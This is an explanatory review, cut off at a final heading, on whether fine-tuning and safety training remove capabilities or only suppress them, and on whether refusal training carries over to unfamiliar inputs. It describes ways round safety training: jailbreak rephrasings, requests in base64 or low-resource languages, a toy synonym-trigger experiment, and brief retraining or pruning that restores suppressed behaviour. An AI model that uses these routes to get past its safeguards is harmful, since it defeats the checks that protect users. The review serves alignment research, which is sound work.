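# Does Fine-Tuning Change What a Language Model Can Do, and Does Safety Training Hold Outside Its Training Data?

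## Background: how models are made safe, and three questions that are often confused

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, which gives it most of its abilities. They then train it for a much shorter period, called fine-tuning or post-training, to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that aims to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave well. Researchers disagree about whether safety training changes the model deeply or only changes its outward behaviour, and whether good behaviour learned on one set of examples holds on inputs that look quite different.

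### The stages of training

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in web pages, books, code and scientific papers. After each prediction, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. As the model improves, it learns grammar, facts and some reasoning. The objective does not distinguish good text from bad, so the model also learns how to continue a threatening letter or a recipe for poison if the corpus contains them. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions.

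The border between this stage and the next has blurred, because present-day base models are trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before fine-tuning begins. Olmo 3 is a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and code for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by 100 billion tokens of midtraining, a stage on selected mathematics, code and question-answering text that already includes instructions and worked reasoning. A.X K2, a Korean model with 688 billion weights, was trained on instruction-style data even in the first stage of pretraining. Such data made up about 3% of the mixture in that stage and 22% in the second, according to SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

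Fine-tuning usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. People or stronger models write answers to a set of prompts, and training aims to make each answer as probable as possible, token by token. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different. A safety example pairs a harmful request with a refusal, or with an answer that helps only with the harmless part. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) points out that this method has the weakness of treating one reference answer as the only right one, even when many would be acceptable.

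Learning from human preferences trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of on example answers. In the standard method, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains for newcomers, annotators rank pairs of answers, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Reinforcement learning then makes the answers that the reward model scores highly more probable, under a constraint that keeps the updates from ruining the model's language. The constraint is often a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions, here over next words, differ. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a variant that needs less compute, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the comparisons.

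In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a program scores the model's answers. For Olmo 3, a mathematics answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise, and code has to pass a set of tests. The model produces several answers to the same problem, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and the answers that scored above average become more probable. The objective is to maximize expected reward. Olmo 3 and A.X K2 are both trained without the KL penalty at this stage, so no term in the objective penalizes the model for moving away from where it started. Ettinger and colleagues saw no instability from dropping the penalty.

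### How much of the training concerns safety

All stages of fine-tuning combined use far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives figures for two open models. SmolLM3 was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining and 37.5 billion in post-training, a ratio of roughly 210 to 1. Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion and 45 billion, roughly 130 to 1. Safety training makes up only a small part of the post-training data.

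| Source and stage | All data | Safety data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, imitation, examples | 9,049,664 | 82,860 | 0.9% |
| SK Telecom, imitation, tokens | 60.59 billion | 0.08 billion | 0.14% |
| Ettinger and colleagues, imitation, prompts (32B reasoning model) | 2,253,916 | 86,224 | 3.8% |
| Ettinger and colleagues, preferences, prompts | 200,000 | 11,881 | 5.9% |
| Ettinger and colleagues, reinforcement learning, prompts | 104,869 | no safety category | – |

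The safety text in A.X K2's imitation stage amounts to about one token for every 100,000 tokens of pretraining. SK Telecom also used safety prompts in the later rounds of reinforcement learning, where a judge model scored answers on nine dimensions of harm and usefulness, but that whole stage used only about 100,000 prompts on all subjects. A newer option is to move the safety data earlier. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion weights on 105 to 198 million tokens of safety data after pretraining and before fine-tuning, and keeps the next-token objective.

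The number of safety examples is a poor guide to how safely the finished model behaves, as the Olmo 3 results show. The 32B reasoning model scored 65.3 on its developers' safety tests after preference tuning, 68.8 after reinforcement learning, and 83.6 after they extended the same reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300. The run's training data had no safety category, although its general chat prompts, some of which a judge model scored for quality, may have contributed to the gain. The sister model that answers without written reasoning fell from 92.1 after imitation training to 89.5 at the end.

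### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a model can do under some input or after some small change, whether or not it normally does it. A propensity is what the model normally tends to do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces this distinction to linguistics, where Noam Chomsky in 1965 separated competence (the underlying capacity) from performance (how that capacity shows on a given occasion). Its example is a base model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format but still gives the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one, so the model has a capacity that its ordinary output doesn't show.

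Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference a mathematical form. They take the usual model of a capability from the theory of educational testing, where the chance of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves,

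P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is now the strength of the tendency, and l and u are the least and the most of it that the task tolerates. The product is a hill. Take someone who must choose between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The even chance is worth most on average, $15, so a reckless person who goes for the $500 does badly, and so does one too timid to gamble at all.

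They tested risk aversion and three other tendencies, not refusal, but refusal also works best at a moderate level. A model that refuses too little will explain how to make a nerve agent, while one that refuses too much won't tell a nurse which dose of a painkiller is dangerous. SK Telecom's data filter addresses both problems by removing examples with unsafe content and examples with excessive refusal. This form of safety training sets the model's propensity to refuse and can leave the underlying capability unchanged.

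Propensity and capability also require different evidence. To measure a propensity, a tester samples ordinary inputs and counts how often the behavior occurs. To show that a capability exists, the tester needs only one success, by any method. Even a hundred failed attempts don't prove that the capability is absent, because the tester may not have found the right method.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

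An input is in-distribution if it resembles the data used in training and out-of-distribution if it does not. The words suggest a line with two sides. In practice unfamiliarity is a matter of degree, and it also comes in kinds, because an input can be ordinary in most respects and strange in one:

- Wording: the training examples contain a blunt request for a phishing email, and the user asks for a scene in a novel in which a character reads one aloud.
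- Language: the examples are in English and the request is in Zulu.
- Task: the examples are questions with answers, and the user pastes in a harmful document and asks for a tidier version.
- Setting: the examples are short conversations, and the model is working as an agent, using tools over many steps towards a goal with little human input.

A.X K2 shows how such gaps arise. SK Telecom collected its safety prompts for imitation training in English and Korean and sorted them into 50 combinations of subject and type of response. None of those prompts was in Spanish. Spanish made up only about 1% of early pretraining, yet the finished model knows nearly as much in Spanish as in English, scoring 87.75% on a general knowledge test in Spanish and 89.75% in English. There is also a gap in setting, since by the report's counts the average safety example in the main imitation stage is about 1,000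 tokens long and the average agent example is nearly 10,000. Safe behaviour in Spanish or in long tasks therefore has to come from generalisation, meaning that the model extends what it learned to cases it wasn't shown. These figures don't show that the model misbehaves in those cases.

There is no agreed way to measure how different one text is from another, so it is easy to use the term "out-of-distribution" loosely. A claim that safety training holds or fails outside its training data is not very informative unless it includes the kind of shift and its rough size.

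### Three questions

Debates about whether safety training is shallow often confuse three questions that need separate answers: whether the unwanted capability survives the training, how easily someone can undo the training, and whether safe behaviour carries over to unfamiliar inputs.

Suppose a model has learned from its pretraining text how to open a particular make of safe without the combination. Its developer trains it on a few hundred English conversations in which it refuses to explain how. Testers then ask in forty languages, in fiction, in code and in the middle of long agent tasks, and the model refuses every time. A researcher with access to the weights then trains it for ten minutes on fifty helpful answers about bicycle locks, and the model gives complete instructions for opening the safe. The capability survived, the refusal training was very easy to undo, and the refusal carried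 over to every kind of request the testers tried. The testers' result still holds after the retraining, because nobody who only typed requests like theirs would have obtained the instructions.

Safety training can be hard to undo and still generalize poorly. For example, a model trained to refuse to explain how to open one make of safe might answer as soon as someone asks in Welsh, even though a researcher would need fifty thousand fine-tuning examples to make it answer in English. If the developer had somehow deleted the model's knowledge of how to open that safe, neither rephrasing the question nor briefly fine-tuning the model on bicycle locks would recover it. But the model might still readily explain how to open a different make of safe, because it kept that knowledge and never learned to refuse.

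The answers constrain one another in one direction. If a capability is really gone, no input can draw it out, and anyone who wants it back must teach it to the model again. But a capability may survive even if the model reliably declines to use it everywhere, just as most adults could break a window but never do.

Which question matters most depends on who might cause the harm. When outsiders can retrain the model, because the developer has published the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service, the pressing question is how easily they can undo the safety training. When people can only send the model text, it matters more whether the safety training carries over to situations outside its training data. This matters even more for an agent that meets situations nobody planned for, even if no one is trying to misuse it.

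### The 2024 agenda and the views that followed

The problem took roughly its present form in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda of 18 challenges and more than 200 open questions. In it, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues argued that it is difficult to assure safety through fine-tuning. By assurance they meant any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or does what its developer intends. They observed that models keep unwanted knowledge after safety training, that a little further training on hostile examples reverses the safety training, and that carefully chosen prompts get around it.

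Anwar and colleagues noted that several research groups had described the effect of fine-tuning as a thin wrapper around capabilities from pretraining, while other work had found that fine-tuning added new ones. They also noted that pretrained language models resist forgetting, which is puzzling because neural networks commonly lose old skills when they learn new ones. If language models did the same, safety training might erase harmful skills. The existing explanations came from vision models or from smaller language models tuned for single tasks, and Anwar and colleagues doubted that these explanations would transfer.

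The evidence they collected on generalisation was mixed. Fine-tuning done mostly in English carried over to many other languages, but it failed for languages with little training text and for requests in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. In a controlled study of reward models that they cited, neither accuracy on familiar data nor a few training examples from a new kind of data predicted how well a model would do on that new kind. Survival, undoing and carry-over are reasons to worry about different failures, though their agenda presented them as reasons for the same worry. The evidence came from models of 2023 and early 2024.

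There are three competing views of what fine-tuning does. The first, the wrapper view, is that fine-tuning adds a small, localised change that alters a capability's output but leaves the capability in place, so safe behaviour may fail wherever that change does not take effect. The second is that later training, given enough of it, builds capabilities the base model lacked. The opposing position, called the superficial alignment hypothesis, is that later training only brings out what pretraining had already put there. The third view is that fine-tuning selects a character, meaning a consistent set of traits and values, from those the model learned to imitate from the many writers in its pretraining text. On this view, a small amount of training can change behaviour in situations very unlike the training examples, for better or worse.

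## The view that fine-tuning puts a thin wrapper over intact capabilities

The most careful case for the wrapper view comes from experiments on very small models. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked what happens to a skill from pretraining when fine-tuning makes it seem to disappear. Fine-tuning might delete the skill, strengthen another skill that takes over, or leave the old skill working and change only what happens to its output. These possibilities are hard to tell apart in a large language model, because researchers seldom know exactly which skills it has or what text it has seen. Jain and colleagues therefore worked mainly with models whose skills they had chosen.

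### What counts as a capability

Their definition concerns the inside of the model and not only its answers. It splits each input x into a part x_i that identifies the task and a part x_d that holds the data. In "count the a's in this string", the instruction is x_i and the string is x_d. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, processes the input in a stack of L layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. A capability C corresponds to a function f_C from data to correct answers. The model M has the capability if, for every input in the capability's domain, there is some layer l at which

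Read_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d).

Read_l is a linear readout, so it uses only weighted sums of the numbers at that layer. By this definition, a model can count a's even if it prints something else, as long as the right count can be read off at some layer. Whether a model has a capability also depends on the domain of inputs. An 8-bit adder can add, although it gives wrong answers for numbers that need nine bits. Jain and colleagues call the definition idealised and don't expect every skill of a large model to fit it.

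Suppose fine-tuning adds a function g after the old capability f_C, so that the model computes g(f_C(x_d)). The old capability is strongly relevant to the new task if this gives correct answers on everything the task covers, and weakly relevant if it does so only on the examples in the fine-tuning data. For a model that has to continue a film review in the same mood, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant, while spotting negative words is weakly relevant because it works on many reviews but fails on "not bad". In the weakly relevant case, Jain and colleagues could often trace g to particular neurons or layers in the later half of the model, and they call such a g a wrapper.

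### The counting experiment

Their main example starts with a model that can count a's. They fine-tune it to count b's, on strings in which b always occurs exactly once more than a. The model can fit every training string either by counting the b's or by counting the a's and adding one. The second rule is a wrapper, in which f counts the a's and g adds one. The wrapped model correctly answers 4 for a new string with three a's and four b's, but it also answers 4 for a string with three a's and seven b's, where the correct answer is 7.

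Jain and colleagues ran this experiment on two kinds of model. They built the first with Tracr, a library that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer, so the model counts a's by construction. The second kind were networks of about 3 million weights, trained on five kinds of counting and indexing task using 250-letter strings from an artificial grammar. They controlled relevance by changing the mix of questions in pretraining. In the weakly relevant condition, 99.9% of the counting questions were about a and 0.1% about b, and the model counted b's correctly only 27% of the time before fine-tuning. In the strongly relevant condition, half the questions were about a and 30% about b, and the model could already count both.

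They also varied how many of the fine-tuning strings contained the coincidence, and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The medium and small rates were a tenth and a hundredth of the average rate in pretraining. The table gives the accuracy at counting b's in new strings where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in the weakly relevant condition.

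| Fine-tuning strings with one more b than a | Large rate | Medium rate | Small rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.8% | 51.8% |
| Half | 99.9% | 98.1% | 23.7% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 85.7% | 8.9% |
| All | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

The models in the bottom row scored 99.9% or 100% on new strings that did contain the coincidence, so an ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training data, would have shown nothing wrong with them.

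The bottom row is weaker evidence for the wrapper view than it appears, because the training data fit counting a's and adding one just as well as counting b's. The row above it is better evidence. In a fifth of its training strings, the number of b's was not one more than the number of a's, so the data favoured counting b's. At the small learning rate, the model still mostly counted a's and added one. At the large rate, it learned to count b's.

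### Four ways of looking for the old skill

The fine-tuned model appeared, from its answers, to have lost much of its ability to count a's. Its accuracy on that task fell from 100% to 17.5% at the medium rate, with the coincidence in every string. Jain and colleagues used several methods to check whether the skill was still there, because each has known pitfalls when used alone.

The most persuasive evidence comes from pruning, which removes parts of a network. The researchers estimated how much removing each neuron would help the model count a's again, then set the top candidates to zero in one step, with no further training. In models fine-tuned at the small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and lowered accuracy on the new task. In a compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy at counting a's by over 60%, though only when the fine-tuning strings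 had contained the coincidence. The pruned model still gave a range of answers, so it wasn't just repeating a common number. It is hard to see how zeroing a dozen neurons could supply a counting procedure that the network lacked.

Probing gave a more mixed result. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers to see what information they contain. In most conditions, a linear probe could recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned models about as well as from the original. Its accuracy dropped at the medium learning rate when the old skill was weakly relevant, which complicates the wrapper view because weak relevance is the condition in which wrappers appear. Probes are also weaker evidence in general, because a model may contain information that it no longer uses.

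Attention maps gave a more direct view of the compiled models. Attention is the mechanism a transformer uses to move information between positions in a text, and a map of it shows which letters a computation uses. The original compiled model used only the a's, and it still used them after fine-tuning at a low learning rate to count b's. A higher rate made it use the b's as well, but even then it gave them almost no attention when every string contained the coincidence.

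In their last method, which they named reverse fine-tuning, Jain and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model again on the original task and counted the steps until the skill returned. Any network of this kind can eventually learn to count a's, so they compared the result with a model that had learned to count b's in pretraining and was now learning to count a's for the first time. That baseline model needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. Models with a strongly relevant capability recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps. Models with a weakly relevant one took about 3,000, only a third fewer than the baseline, even though the wrapper is clearest in that condition. Something of the skill remained in those models, but calling it "intact" overstates how much.

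In a variation closer to safety training, fine-tuning taught the model to answer wrongly by giving the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. Reverse fine-tuning brought the old skill back about as quickly as it did after the ordinary procedure.

Another experiment by Jain and colleagues imitates a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training. They gave the model three different symbols that all meant "count". In pretraining, one symbol appeared with every letter, and the other two appeared only with a. Fine-tuning then taught the model to count b's, using only the first symbol. Afterwards the model failed to count a's when the request used that symbol, and counted them perfectly when the request used either of the others, provided that b had been common enough in pretraining. This matches, on a small scale, the wrapper view's prediction about unfamiliar wording,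 because fine-tuning changed the model's response to one symbol but not to its synonyms. With the synonyms, the model did not apply the new rule, whereas in the error with seven b's it applied the new rule and the rule was wrong.

### Plot twists that come back

To test a task closer to natural language than counting letters, Jain and colleagues also trained models with 91 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by larger models. Each story comes with an instruction that lists features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a plot twist. After pretraining, they tried three ways to remove the ability to write twists. The simplest was to train further on stories without twists. In the second, they did the same but also relabelled stories with foreshadowing as twist stories. In the third, they put the instruction to write a twist in front of stories that had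 none, so that the model learned to ignore the request.

They then trained each model on twist stories and used a classifier with 92% accuracy to estimate what share of the new stories contained a twist. The control model's pretraining data contained no twist stories. Ranges in the table cover two learning rates.

| Attempted removal | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
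| Twist stories left out | 44–69% | 81–88% | 75–81% | 82–94% |
| Foreshadowing relabelled as twist | 31–50% | 81–88% | 50–62% | 75–81% |
| Twist requests paired with twistless stories | 12% | 44–56% | 69–81% | 75–81% |
| Control | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Leaving out the twist stories hardly suppressed twists, so the quick recovery in the top row isn't surprising. The fair comparison is between the bottom two rows, which start at the same level. The model that could once write twists was ahead within 30 steps and well ahead after 300, but the control caught up by 3,000.

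Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. If so, the lead after 30 steps is only two to four stories. The prediction error on twist stories is a steadier measure, and it agrees with the percentages. Within 30 to 300 steps, the fine-tuned models' error fell to a level that the control never reached. Probes could also still detect twists in the fine-tuned models almost as well as before, at least at the lower learning rate, although recognising a twist is easier than writing one.

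### From counting to safety training

Jain and colleagues therefore warned that a developer could accidentally remove a model's "safety wrapper" by fine-tuning it on an unrelated task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, similarly suggests that current fine-tuning methods mostly make shallow edits to what a model already has, and that training a model to refuse harmful requests may therefore be easy to undo.

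That conclusion depends on how gentle the fine-tuning is. After fine-tuning at the highest learning rate, reverse fine-tuning did not restore the compiled counting model's original skill. In a second compiled task, finding the fifth-largest letter in a string, even moderate rates damaged the sorting step the skill relied on. In the trained networks, the skill could be recovered even after fine-tuning at the highest rate. The results from trained networks deserve more weight, since compiled weights are mostly zeros and look little like those produced by training. Jain and colleagues restricted their claim to learning rates one to three orders of magnitude below those of pretraining, which they describe as common practice. Their evidence does not cover fine-tuning at higher rates or for longer.

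Refusal also fits the scheme of f and g awkwardly. The counting model worked out the count, then used it to compute a different number. A model can refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent without first working out the recipe. It does have to recognise the request as harmful, a separate skill that pretraining probably also taught. In the terms above, that skill could be strongly relevant to refusal, and the counting experiments found that fine-tuning amplifies strongly relevant skills and generalises better from them. The same results can therefore support a more hopeful forecast about unfamiliar inputs, if the safety data is varied enough that recognising harm works better than spotting certain words. We can't tell from these experiments which description fits real safety training.

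### Does the old machinery survive in larger models?

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for a mechanism in Llama-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, that survived in three fine-tuned versions of it. In their object-tracking task, the model reads that the apple is in box F, the computer in box Q and so on for seven boxes, then completes "Box F contains the". In the original model, they found a circuit (a small set of components that performs the task together) made up of 72 attention heads, the units that carry out attention. When they replaced every other head's output with its average, the circuit alone matched the whole model's accuracy of 66%.

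Prakash and colleagues then ran the same 72 heads, without adjusting them, in the fine-tuned versions. In a version trained on conversations, the circuit achieved 97% of the full model's accuracy. Two versions trained on arithmetic had improved to 82% accuracy on the box task, and the original circuit achieved 88% and 89% of their full accuracy. When the researchers searched the arithmetic versions for circuits again, they found larger ones of 175 heads, which roughly contained the original 72. They also copied the activity of the heads that fetch the answer from an arithmetic version into the original model. The original then performed as well as the fine-tuned model, so the two models' internal codes were evidently still compatible.

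This is good evidence that fine-tuning builds on existing mechanisms in models that people used. It is weaker evidence for a wrapper, because the improvement occurred within the old mechanism and nobody had tried to suppress the skill. Prakash and colleagues also note that they studied a single task. Other work supports a similar conclusion. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) cites a study by Kotha and colleagues for the finding that fine-tuning mainly changes which inputs trigger a skill and does not overwrite the skill. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises related research in which fine-tuning changed a model's confidence in its answers more than where it stores facts.

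The thin-wrapper view fits less well when the model starts out bad at the task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that earlier studies chose tasks the model could already do well, so fine-tuning had little to do except strengthen existing mechanisms. They fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights on five kinds of mathematical problem, such as finding least common multiples, and compared the circuits at successive points in training. The components stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much, mostly in the middle layers. Some of that change may be noise, because they kept only the highest-scoring 5% of connections, and a small shift in score can move a connection across the cut-off. Even so, changes to connections in the middle of a network are hard to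 describe as a thin wrapper over its output. The result doesn't show whether these changes made the model lose any skill it had before.

### Small changes that are not local

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined training against unwanted behaviour, which neither of those studies did. The researchers used the preference method DPO to train GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million weights, to produce less toxic text (insults and obscenities). On prompts chosen to provoke such text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The researchers had already located groups of weights that promote toxic words when activated, and the training hardly changed them. It hardly changed the other weights either. The cosine similarity between old and new weights, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction,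 was above 0.99 throughout the model.

The model wrote less toxic text because tiny changes across many layers added up to an offset that moved its internal state away from the region that activates the toxic weights. When Lee and colleagues amplified some parts that DPO had left in place, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. So the capability had survived preference training on natural language, and someone with access to the weights could easily bring it back.

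Lee and colleagues point out that the change they found was spread thinly over the whole network, whereas the wrapper in the counting models sat in a few late components. They suggest that the penalty on KL divergence may explain the difference, because it discourages large changes anywhere and so favours many small ones. If they are right, the reinforcement learning stages of Olmo 3 and A.X K2, which dropped that penalty, could leave larger and more concentrated changes, though this is still a conjecture.

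Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and three newer models, the largest with 8 billion weights. The weights again barely changed. But when they reproduced only the drop in the toxic neurons' activity, they obtained between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from shifts across all the neurons in the same type of layer. Training had shifted these neurons' combined effect away from toxicity, with a little over half now pushing the output away from it and the others pushing towards it.

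The change made by fine-tuning can be thin because it is small everywhere or because it is confined to a few places. In the counting models it was often confined to a few neurons, which is why pruning worked so well. The larger models trained against toxicity changed slightly everywhere, so no handful of neurons would be an obvious choice for pruning. For these larger models, the wrapper view's claim that the capability survives holds up better than its claim that the change is localised.

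### How small is small?

Even how small the change looks depends on the measure. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a model with a billion weights, on four tasks separately and compared its activations (the numbers that pass between layers) before and after. Their cosine similarity never fell below 0.96. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, which represents activations as combinations of a few features out of many thousands, each ideally standing for one concept. The similarity between those features in a late layer fell to 0.557 after training on logical inference and to 0.707 after training on 2,000 refusals of harmful requests.

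The lower figures probably overstate the change. This tool counts a feature as active only above a threshold, so a slight shift can switch it on or off. The tool also learned its features from the original model, so it may fit the new one less well. The original model had already been through instruction training, so the experiment doesn't measure the step from base model to assistant. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat a similarity of 0.99 as proof that little changed.

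The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the training method. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six methods of preference training to three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion weights. They measured how clearly a linear probe could separate preferred from rejected answers inside each model. Two methods left the separation much as it was, two made it clearer, and two, DPO and a method called ORPO, made it less clear in two of the three models. The same method could have different effects in different model families. After ORPO, the Llama model's score on a test of conversation, mathematics and coding dropped from 6.33 to 2.12, which doesn't look like the effect of a thin wrapper. The probes and feature comparisons can't show whether those abilities were gone or only suppressed. Reverse fine-tuning was designed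 to answer that kind of question.

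## The view that later training adds capabilities, and the reply that it only brings them out

Research on wrappers is about whether fine-tuning removes capabilities. Whether later training can add new ones matters just as much for safety, because a developer who tests a base model for dangerous skills and finds none needs to know whether fine-tuning could create some.

### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, argued that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment, their word for the training that turns it into an assistant, only teaches it which format to use with people. If this "superficial alignment hypothesis" is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. They fine-tuned a model on 1,000 varied prompts with answers that were all in the style of a helpful assistant, and it followed instructions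 well.

The main objection is that performance on many tasks keeps rising long after the first thousand examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from three families on growing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that combine several facts. Accuracy P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

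P ∝ D^(1/b),

where b is a constant that depends on the model and task. If b were 5, each doubling of the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. Such a curve has to flatten eventually, since accuracy stops at 100%, but it did not level off after a few hundred examples as the hypothesis suggests.

Raghavendra and colleagues also found that style and skill improve at different speeds. After 100 examples, a model had mostly learned to format its answers correctly, but its reasoning errors kept falling with more data. A model trained on 1,000 school mathematics examples solved 46.5% of the test problems, while one trained on the 1,000 general examples from *LIMA* solved 14.7%. Yet a judge model preferred the *LIMA*-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time, so a test that rewards a pleasant style would have hidden the difference in mathematical skill.

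In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (Interconnects), Nathan Lambert also rejects the hypothesis but defends the broader idea that later training elicits (draws out) what the base model can already do. This includes behaviour such as long written reasoning as well as style. Rising scores do not refute this idea, because a model might need thousands of examples to become reliable at something it could already do occasionally.

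### Measuring superficiality in bits

Much of this disagreement comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "capabilities". In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace both words with a length. They define the complexity of a task T at score δ as the length of the shortest program P that reaches that score:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }.

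They then let the program use a model's weights θ without counting them towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

The difference, I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ), is the information that the model contains about the task. A program that solves 90% of school mathematics problems on its own would be very long, because it would have to interpret English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. If the program could call a good language model, a short prompt might be enough. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many complex tasks can be solved by a short program with access to the pretrained weights.

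Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, but the length of any working program is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs from prompts, from compressed training examples used to fine-tune the model, and from small sets of additional weights. On school mathematics, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% with no help. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%.

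They also compared the same models at different stages of training. With random weights, no program they found got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on these problems. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6%, but reaching it took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. So pretraining made a good score reachable, and post-training shortened the program needed to reach it by orders of magnitude. Part of that shortening may come from the post-training data, which included training problems from the same benchmark.

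This framework answers Raghavendra and colleagues by including the target score in its definition. A task can require only a short program to reach 70% but a very long one to reach 95%. The framework also shows that the hypothesis is weak in mathematics for SmolLM3, the smallest model in the study. Before post-training, the model needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly its own size, to reach its best score. Post-training then raised its best score from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than shorten the program needed to reach a given score.

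A short program also does not prove that the skill was already there. The program may carry new information that the model can use well because pretraining made it a fast learner. As plain text, 151 kilobytes is about 25,000 words, which is tiny next to the terabytes of pretraining data but more than enough for a set of instructions.

### Many tries at the same problem

The dispute is sharper for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, because there the model has no example answers to copy. It learns only from its own attempts, so it is not obvious where a new capability could come from. Researchers usually look for one by giving the model many tries at each problem. If a single try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

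pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 2% chance of success per try fails 64 times in a row with probability 0.98^64, or about 27%, so it succeeds at least once with probability of about 73%. The table gives the same calculation for other values.

| Chance per try | 8 tries | 64 tries | 256 tries | 1,024 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 99% | nearly 100% |
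| 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 40% | 87% |

With one try, pass@k measures something close to a propensity. With many, it comes closer to measuring a capability.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared the pass@k of base models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images. For code and images, the starting models had already had some fine-tuning. The trained models did better with one try, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. In one training run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

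Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single try while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose that a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Its average chance of solving a problem is 16% with one try and 86% with 64 tries. Training then raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. The average is now 45% with one try, but it can't exceed 50% with any number of tries.

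Lucky guesses could also make a base model look good at large k, since wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. At least one solution was sound for 24 of 25 school problems that the base model rarely solved, and for five of six competition problems, leaving out one unclear case. Their evidence that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning is weaker, as it rests partly on the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers to just two problems.

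Their claim is about reinforcement learning as developers practised it in early 2025, not all later training. A model trained by distillation, which means imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model, beat its base model however many tries each was given.

### How much was already there

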